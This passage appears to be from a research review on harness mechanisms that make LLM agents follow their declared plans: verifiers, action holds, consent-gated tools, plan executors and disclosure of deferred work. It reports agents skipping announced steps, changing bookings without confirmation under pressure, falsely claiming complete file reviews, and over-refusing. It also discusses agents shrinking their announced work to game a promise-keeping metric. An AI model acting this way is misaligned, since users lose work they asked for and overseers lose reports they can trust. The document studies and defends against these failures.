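*CANDID* (2026) combines a gate with a separate verifier for agents that operate desktop programs. The verifier receives the task, the latest screenshot and the recent record, and returns a verdict, a reason and any missing steps. Its prompt says that wrongly rejecting a finished task is better than accepting an unfinished one. If the verifier judges the task unfinished, the agent continues with this feedback in its next prompt.

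Checks can also fail. If a check crashes in the *Research-Native by Construction* harness, the harness records the error and continues. This protects the run, but the crashed check won't catch any skipped steps.

### Holding an action until the log supports it

An end-of-turn check comes too late for some steps. Suppose the billing agent had planned to reproduce the bug before fixing it, but skipped that step. The check would reveal the omission only after the edit, when the bug might no longer appear.

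Xu and colleagues built a system called ECLoop to hold back a coding agent's edits and submissions until it has seen the evidence it needs. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, and writes conditions. For example, before editing a function, the agent must have looked at the code that calls it.
2. Ordinary software matches each condition to specific functions or files and discards any that it can't check.
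3. As the agent works, the software compares the conditions with the log of commands and their results, and lists the unmet ones in the model's context.
4. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, the software looks for unmet conditions on that particular action.

For a proposed action *a* at step *t*, the unmet conditions are

*U*ₜ(*a*) = {*φ* ∈ *C*ₜ : *φ* applies to *a*, and the log does not yet satisfy *φ*}

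Here *C*ₜ is the set of conditions the software can check at that point. If *U*ₜ(*a*) is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ECLoop holds it and tells the model what is missing. The agent can always read and search files. After three holds on the same target, ECLoop lets the action through and records which conditions the agent never met.

Xu and colleagues ran ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with two models and two harnesses (Codex and mini-swe-agent, a small research harness).

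| Harness | Model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% |
| mini-swe-agent | MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% |

The agents also used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens, including the tokens for writing the conditions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to agents spending less effort on unsupported edits. By contrast, having the model review and revise its own finished patch slightly reduced the number of tasks solved.

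In a smaller test on 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini, the full system solved 68. It solved 58 without the holds, when the list of missing evidence was still in the context, and 63 with the holds but no list. The sample is small, but the differences suggest that informing the agent and holding its actions both help.

ECLoop also made some results worse. In mini-swe-agent, each model failed nine tasks that it had solved without ECLoop. Xu and colleagues explain that the agents used up their three holds and then made an edit without enough support. An agent can also satisfy a condition by opening the right file and still misunderstand the code in it.

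These experiments don't directly test whether an agent follows its stated plan, because ECLoop takes its conditions from the bug report, not from the agent's plan. The same mechanism could enforce a declared step, for example by blocking a submission until the log contains the promised test run.

### Approval that controls the tools

When a user approves a plan in the chat, the approval only adds text to the context, and the agent may still do something else, as Reddit users have complained. The harness can make the approval binding by withholding the necessary tools until the user approves the plan.

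Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a software library that works this way. A developer defines a set of states for the conversation and decides which tools the agent can use in each one:

allowed(*s*) = {*a* : *δ*(*s*, *a*) is defined}

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action, and *δ*(*s*, *a*) gives the possible next states. The harness offers the model only the tools in allowed(*s*). If the model calls another tool, the call returns an error and has no effect. The library also rejects any set of states with a dead end, so a permitted route to some outcome always exists.

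Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The Concordat agent had two states and could look things up in both, but it could change bookings only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

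Sikaroudi put the agents under pressure by telling the simulated customers to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, they were to push back, for example with "just do it and stop asking", and say yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
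| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the harness and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". The standard agents' violations are more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the unconfirmed changes and found only two cases in which the customer had arguably agreed, by saying "go ahead". When the customers cooperated, the standard Haiku agent did not break the rule in any of the 50 tasks.

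Checking only the outcome would have missed most of these violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the bookings ended up as the task required.

The differences in tasks passed were not statistically significant, but the tests were too small to rule out a moderate loss. The Haiku agent mainly struggled with what to do without the tools. The Concordat agent failed 13 task-runs that the standard agent passed, and in 11 of them it had transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then told the agent to explain that it needed a clear yes, restate the change and ask again. With GPT-4.1, the agent with these instructions transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. The model had changed too, so the improvement may not be due to the instructions alone.

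The test for consent is crude. Sikaroudi points out that it would accept "yes, but not that one" and that a button would be a better way to confirm. A "yes" also unlocks every tool for changing bookings until the customer's next message, and the harness doesn't check that the agent makes the change it described.

To enforce a whole plan, the harness could store the version the user approved and give the agent only the tools for the plan's current step. To leave out the fax log, the migration agent would have to submit a revised plan and wait for approval. But the work would stall if the user was asleep, and a user who had to approve every small change would probably start agreeing without reading.

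### A program that runs the steps

Under the methods described so far, the model still chooses its next action. A program can instead store the plan, start each step in order, and ask the model only for the tool calls needed for that step. In the billing task, the program would start the test step as soon as the edit was finished, whatever the model wrote about the edit.

Oota and colleagues test this approach, which they call Planning-as-Routing, with three models. The model first chooses one of four planning modes, and a fixed rule sends the task to the program for that mode, called an executor:

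- The predefined executor gets a complete plan from the model and carries out the steps without changing them.
- The sequential executor carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals, passes them to separate workers and combines their results.
- The search executor gets up to four competing plans, carries out each one from a fresh start, and has a judging model pick the best run.

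They compared these executors with an ordinary ReAct loop, with and without a declared plan in its context. On three of the four benchmarks, fewer than half of the ordinary loop's runs kept to the declared order of steps. The table gives the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two of the benchmarks.

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
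| Ordinary loop with a plan in the context | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Executor for the mode the model chose | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Best single executor for all tasks | 91.8% (search) | 44.2% (hierarchical) |

The paper's headline result is that executors raised success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92 and on SWE-bench Verified from 0.36 to 0.44. Both higher figures come from using one executor for every task, and the researchers could identify the best one only after trying all four on the same tasks. When the model chose the mode, as it is meant to in the full system, the gains were smaller, and success on SWE-bench was only about three points higher than with no plan.

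The search executor also had several attempts at each task. To measure how much that helped, Oota and colleagues ran the ordinary loop three times per task on ALFWorld and had the same judge choose a run. Success rose to 52.6%, still far below 91.8%. Even with a perfect judge, it would have reached only 60.0%, so most of the gain must have another source. Fresh starts are rarely available outside a simulation. The migration agent, for example, can't wipe a server and then try another plan. The hierarchical executor doesn't rely on fresh starts and still reached 84.0%.

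Extra computation is another possible explanation. The hierarchical and search executors generally used more tokens than the sequential and predefined executors or either version of the ordinary loop, mainly because they called the model more often. But success didn't consistently rise with token use. On ALFWorld, with DeepSeek and Qwen3.6-35B, search solved more tasks than the hierarchical executor while using fewer tokens. The sequential and predefined executors also did better with DeepSeek than the ordinary loop with a plan, at 63.3% and 55.6% respectively.

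### Faithful by construction

Oota and colleagues count the runs with an executor as faithful by construction, because the program determines the order of the steps. They did not check these runs with the step-order test they used on the ordinary loop, so the comparison does not show how well a model would keep to its plan on its own.

An agent can also start its steps in the right order without finishing them. On SWE-bench, the hierarchical executor with DeepSeek planned an average of 13.65 steps per task but completed only 2.04 within the execution budget. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks yet solved more tasks than any other executor, so its advantage can't come from completing its plans. A user promised a documentation update could still go without one if the budget ran out first.

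The sequential executor, by contrast, completed 100% of its planned steps on ALFWorld. But it can revise steps it hasn't reached yet, so this figure doesn't measure how closely it kept to its original plan.

An executor can also carry out a bad plan faithfully. Suppose a household agent plans to take a mug from the countertop, wash it and put it in the coffee machine, but the mug is in a cupboard. The predefined executor would go to the sink without it. All three models did better on ALFWorld with the sequential executor, which can revise the plan, but two of the three did better on SWE-bench with the predefined one. Revising the plan therefore doesn't always help.

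Reading a plan in advance may not reveal whether it will work. On ALFWorld, a model rated plans from 0 to 3, and its ratings barely correlated with success (at most 0.18). A person might judge better, but this result is a reason not to rely on a user's approval to catch a poor plan.

The models also chose planning modes badly. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, so that it used each mode as often as before but no longer matched the mode to the task. The real choices did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark they tested. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded 72.1% of the time with its real choices and 74.5% with the shuffled ones.

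Letting DeepSeek reason before choosing lowered its success on ALFWorld to 65.6%. Adding examples of tasks paired with suitable modes then raised it to 81.2%, but using search for every task still did better. The best single executor beat the model's own choices in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A developer would therefore do better to try the executors on a sample of their own tasks and pick one than to let the model choose.

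### Allowing the plan to change

Some enforcement methods also hinder justified changes to a plan. For example, the billing agent might find that the documentation doesn't mention dates, which would be a reason to drop that step.

| Method | Can the agent drop the step? | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the plan | Yes | Only if the agent mentions it |
| Status list | Yes | Only if the list keeps a record of dropped steps and the user can see it |
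| End-of-turn check | Yes, with a reason | Yes, at the end of the turn |
| Conditions on single actions | Only if the developer provides an exception or the holds run out | Only if the harness reports it |
| User approval | Only if the user agrees | Yes, in advance |
| Program in control | Only if the executor can revise the plan | Only if the developer adds a message |

In *Omni-Workspace*, each new status list replaces the old one but keeps completed items, so a model could remove an open item by leaving it out. An end-of-turn check should therefore compare the final list with the first. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* has a "cancelled" status, which keeps a dropped step visible.

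The harness also needs to update its copy of the plan after a justified change. Otherwise, its reminders will keep directing the agent to a step it was right to drop.

An end-of-turn check is enough for the billing documentation but not for the fax log, because the user has to hear about that omission before the technician wipes the old server. The harness should therefore require approval before the agent skips the fax log table, even if the agent can freely change the rest of the plan.

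## Saying in advance what will be left undone

Enforcing a plan takes time and attention, and some steps aren't worth it. A developer can instead have the agent promise only what it will do in the current turn and list everything else separately. The billing agent could then have skipped the documentation update without breaking a promise, and the user would have known from the start that the update was still to be done.

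### Two rules for Codex

OpenAI's guide for Codex contains two such rules in its recommended prompt, one for the start of the work and one for the end. The first, "promise discipline", tells the model: "Avoid committing to tests/broad refactors unless you will do them now." (A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does.) The agent must include such a step in the plan only if it will do the work in this turn, and otherwise label it as an optional next step.

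The second rule, "plan closure", requires the agent to mark every item it announced as done, blocked or cancelled before finishing. For each blocked item, it must also ask the user a specific question.

The table shows what happened in the billing example and what might have happened under both rules if the agent had tried and failed to run the tests.

| Stage | As it happened | Under both rules |
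|---|---|---|
| Plan | "I will fix the bug, run the tests and update the documentation." | Fix the leap-year check. Run the billing tests. |
| After the edit | The agent makes no more tool calls. | The agent tries to start the tests and gets an error because the test program is missing. |
| Closing message | "I've corrected the leap-year check in dates.py." | "I've corrected the leap-year check in dates.py. Tests: blocked, because the test program is missing. May I install it? Optional next step: update the documentation." |

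Both agents changed the same line of code, but the second agent's user knows that nobody has tested the change. The user would have learned this even if the agent had never meant to run the tests, because it would still have listed them as an optional next step. The rule names only tests and broad refactors, so applying it to documentation is a small extension.

OpenAI's planning tool doesn't fit the second rule well because it has no status for a blocked or cancelled step. The agent can attach an explanation to the whole list, but not to a single step. If an agent cancels the documentation update and explains this correctly in its closing message, the list could still show the step as pending, and an end-of-turn check that reads only the list would send the agent back to work. Developers could solve the problem by adding two statuses and a field for the reason, since OpenAI invites them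 to customise the tool.

OpenAI publishes no separate measurement of either rule. It says it optimised the whole prompt against internal tests of qualities such as correctness, completeness and bias for action. The prompt contains dozens of other instructions, so even a published score for the whole prompt wouldn't show what these two rules contribute. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same tasks with and without each rule, then count the steps the agent announced but skipped and the requests it left unfinished.

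OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends similar disclosures and also gives no figures. In a sample prompt for customer service, the final answer has to list the completed actions and anything that blocked the rest. A coding agent that can't validate its changes has to explain why and describe the next best check. Without the test program, for instance, the billing agent might suggest entering 29 February by hand. The guide also suggests opening a long task with a short message that states only the first step, so the agent commits to much less than it would with a complete plan.

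### Three fixes for promises about later

The best measurements of this approach concern promises of work after the turn. Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the four smaller models from their study of such promises:

1. They added a short factual paragraph about the runtime to the system prompt. For an assistant without tools, it begins: "You run only when the user sends a message."
2. They added a card of instructions instead. With a scheduler available, the card tells the model to call it at once for anything the user wants later, to promise nothing it hasn't scheduled, and to say plainly if no tool can do the job.
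3. They ran their automatic checker on every finished reply. If it found an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim, the model that wrote the reply had to rewrite it.

The table gives the rates for the general assistant, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
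| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about the runtime | 25.0% (−20.9) | 14.7% (−0.1) | 8.8% (+1.9) |
| Card of instructions | 5.3% (−40.6) | 10.4% (−4.4) | 15.7% (+8.8) |
| Rewriting flagged replies | 3.4% (−42.5) | 2.3% (−12.5) | 7.7% (+0.8) |

When the assistant had no tools, a paragraph that only stated the facts removed nearly half the failures, mostly by turning promises into honest replies. The share of replies that declined the request or told users how to get the result themselves rose from 41.2% to 63.8%. None of these refusals were unwarranted, because an assistant without tools can't carry out any of the requests. When the assistant had a scheduler, the same kind of paragraph didn't change the failure rate.

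The card worked far better without tools than with a scheduler, and the results by type of request suggest why. With a scheduler available, the card cut failures from 14% to 6% on requests for a callback and from 62% to 38% on requests to remember something, averaged over the general assistant and the customer-service version. A scheduler can't fully serve either kind of request. It can serve reminders, where the failure rate was 3% with or without the card. The card thus led the models to make fewer promises they couldn't keep, but also to decline reminders they could have set.

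### Why the tool still goes unused

None of the three fixes reliably makes the model call the tool it has. The paragraph of facts doesn't include an instruction to call it. If anything, the share of feasible promises made without the necessary call rose by 6.4 points, though the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to +13.2.

The card does ask for the call, yet that share hardly moved (+0.7 points). A likely reason is that a model can obey the rule against unscheduled promises without making the call, by dropping the promise and declining, which leaves the user without a reminder.

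Rewriting the reply comes too late to help, because it changes the text but not the turn's tool calls. Suppose the assistant has a reminder tool and writes "I'll remind you at nine" without calling it. The rewritten reply drops the promise and may suggest that the user set a phone alarm, even though the assistant could have set the reminder itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model itself would have to change. A harness might do better by sending the flagged reply back while the tools are still available, as an end-of-turn check does, but they didn't test this.

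The large gain from rewriting also calls for some caution. The checker, which flagged 29.2% of the replies, is prone to false alarms. Because it scored the rewritten replies too, a change to a reply that was already fine can count as an improvement. Rewriting requires running the checker once on every reply. The checker relies on GPT-6.1 Sol, which by its own judging failed in only 1.7% of cases without tools once it had the facts about its runtime. A developer who can afford to have GPT-6.1 Sol check every reply might do about as well by having it write them.

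The averages combine opposite effects in different models. With a scheduler, the paragraph of facts raised Gemma's over-refusal from 9.3% to 18.1% but lowered Qwen's from 15.0% to 10.9%. Developers should therefore test this fix on their own model before assuming it does no harm.

### A record of deferred work

An honest "I can't do that now" still leaves the work undone, and somebody has to remember it. The records that Zhao and Wu used for an agent's intentions hold a trigger, an action and a status. Deferred work also needs a reason, so that the user can object to it, and an owner, because the person or program that finishes the job may not be the agent. For the billing task, the record might look like this:

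| Item | Reason | Owner | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the billing tests | The test program is missing | Agent | The user allows the installation | Blocked |
| Update the documentation | The fix doesn't depend on it | User | The user wants the update | Optional |
| Check that tonight's run accepts 29 February | The run hasn't started | Agent | The run ends | Scheduled |
| Tell the finance team that the fix is untested | The agent can't contact the team | User | Before tonight's run | Open |

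The owner has to be someone who can do the work and knows about it. In Tang and colleagues' study, 27.3% of the promises the customer-service assistant made without tools were that a colleague or the team would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. Naming a colleague doesn't make them the owner if the assistant can't reach them. When the models could create tickets for human staff, empty promises of this kind disappeared. The last row of the table makes the user the owner for the same reason, and the closing message has to tell them about it, since they may not open the record before tonight.

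The trigger must be something that will reach the owner. If the agent is the owner and the trigger is a time or an event, the agent should have made a scheduler call for the entry. The harness can check this without trusting the agent's prose by filling in the record from the agent's calls. In the simulated tools that Tang and colleagues built, the scheduler takes an instruction with a time or an event, and the ticket tool takes a requested action and a due date. Together, these inputs cover most of the record's fields. An entry marked "scheduled" without a matching call would be an unanchored promise, which the harness could flag.

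The record should sit in a file or database outside the model's context, where compaction can't remove it. Completed and cancelled items should stay in it with their reasons.

### Registering an analysis before running it

Scientists have a formal version of this practice, called preregistration. Before they see the data, researchers write down their hypothesis, how much data they will collect, which observations they will exclude and which analysis they will use to test the hypothesis. They deposit a dated copy in a registry. They can still run other analyses, but readers can tell that these were not planned in advance.

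In the earlier reminder letter example, the agent would have registered a single test in a named region at the 5% level. It could have reported its four other tests as exploratory. The company would then have known that a striking result in one of those four regions was a reason to run a new test there before sending the letter to every customer.

Researchers who preregister a study often depart from the plan, and many don't say so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two had no deviations, one disclosed all of its deviations, and nine disclosed none. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the outcomes reported in 67 clinical trials in leading journals with those the researchers had specified beforehand, and found that 58 trials had discrepancies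 that called for a correction letter.

These are small samples from a handful of journals, and the psychology studies date from the early years of the practice in that field, so the figures don't show how common such deviations are in science today. Many of the deviations may have been sensible. But the researchers in both cases had put their plans on record, and an outside team still had to find out what they had changed.

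An agent's plan should be easier to compare with its work, because the harness logs every tool call. Making sure the plan came first is harder, because an agent can try a dozen analyses in a few minutes and then write an "advance" plan for the one that worked. To prevent this, the harness could withhold the data until the agent has filed its plan, much as Sikaroudi's library withholds booking tools until the customer says yes. It would save the plan where the agent can't edit it, and at the end attach a list of every analysis in the log that the plan doesn't mention.

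If the data turned out to be damaged, the agent could file a dated revision explaining why the plan changed, and both versions would stay on record. But registration wouldn't make the agent do the work. The qwen3.7-max run that ended after 65 seconds had already written a hypothesis and the criteria that would falsify it.

### What developers say they want

Some of the general norms that developers publish for their models also bear on unfinished work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. An agent that skips a requested step merely because the step is tedious therefore breaks this rule, which is more basic than any rule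 about plans.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two principles for agents, added in September 2025. The first compares an agent to a consultant working under a written scope of work, who may take actions, pursue subgoals and incur costs only with the client's explicit or implied agreement. Under the second, agents should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. Both mainly address agents that do too much, but an agent that quietly shrinks the job has also departed from what the client agreed to. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An assistant that promises a reminder it cannot send is plainly being unclear about its limits.

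Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes two relevant standards of good professional work: doing what one says one will do, and being honest about what one did and didn't do. An agent that skips an announced step and discloses the omission meets the second standard but not the first.

These documents describe aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and say that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems toward it. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, models from both companies often left files unread without disclosing it, so the published norms don't reliably describe what a given agent will do.

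### The risk of excusing less work

A sceptic could object that all this gives an agent an easy way out. If it can label any tiresome step as optional, it never has to break a promise, and the user gets less work along with a tidy list of what is missing. A developer who measured only kept promises would even reward this. Take the share of announced steps that the agent carries out:

| Agent | Steps announced | Steps done | Share kept |
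|---|---|---|---|
| Original billing agent | Fix, tests, documentation | Fix | 33% |
| Cautious agent | Fix | Fix | 100% |
| Ambitious agent | Fix, tests, documentation | Fix, tests | 67% |

The cautious agent gets a perfect score for the same work as the original one, and beats the agent that did the most.

Some evidence supports the worry. The card of instructions more than doubled over-refusal among models that had a scheduler. In the file reviews, agents that admitted leaving files unread missed more defects than agents that falsely claimed a complete review. The second result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the chance to disclose made agents do less, but it shows that honest reporting and thorough work don't always go together.

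OpenAI's Codex prompt is also somewhat ambiguous. It tells the model to carry changes through implementation and verification within the turn whenever feasible, which would make the billing tests part of the job. But it also lists tests among the "logical next steps" the model can offer in its closing message. A model could read that as permission to skip tests that the first instruction requires.

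The objection is a good reason to measure disclosure against the user's request as well as the agent's plan. Tang and colleagues' over-refusal rate serves this purpose for promises. The developer of a coding agent could count how much of the requested work the agent finished, as well as how many of its announced steps it carried out, so that the cautious agent would lose its advantage over the ambitious one.

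People should also be able to check an agent's reasons for leaving a step undone. "The test program is missing" is easy to check, because the log should contain a failed attempt to start it. "Out of scope" is harder to check, and an agent should use it only for steps that nobody asked for and that the requested result doesn't depend on. The tests don't meet the second condition, because the finance team will rely on the fix tonight. Ordering the agent to finish no matter what would be a poor remedy, given how many more rules some models broke under that kind of pressure.

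The timing of the disclosure matters too. If the billing agent says before it starts that it won't run the tests, the user can insist on them, run them personally, or hold back the message to the finance team. If it says so only in its closing message, a user who has already gone home won't read it until the next morning, after the invoices have gone out.
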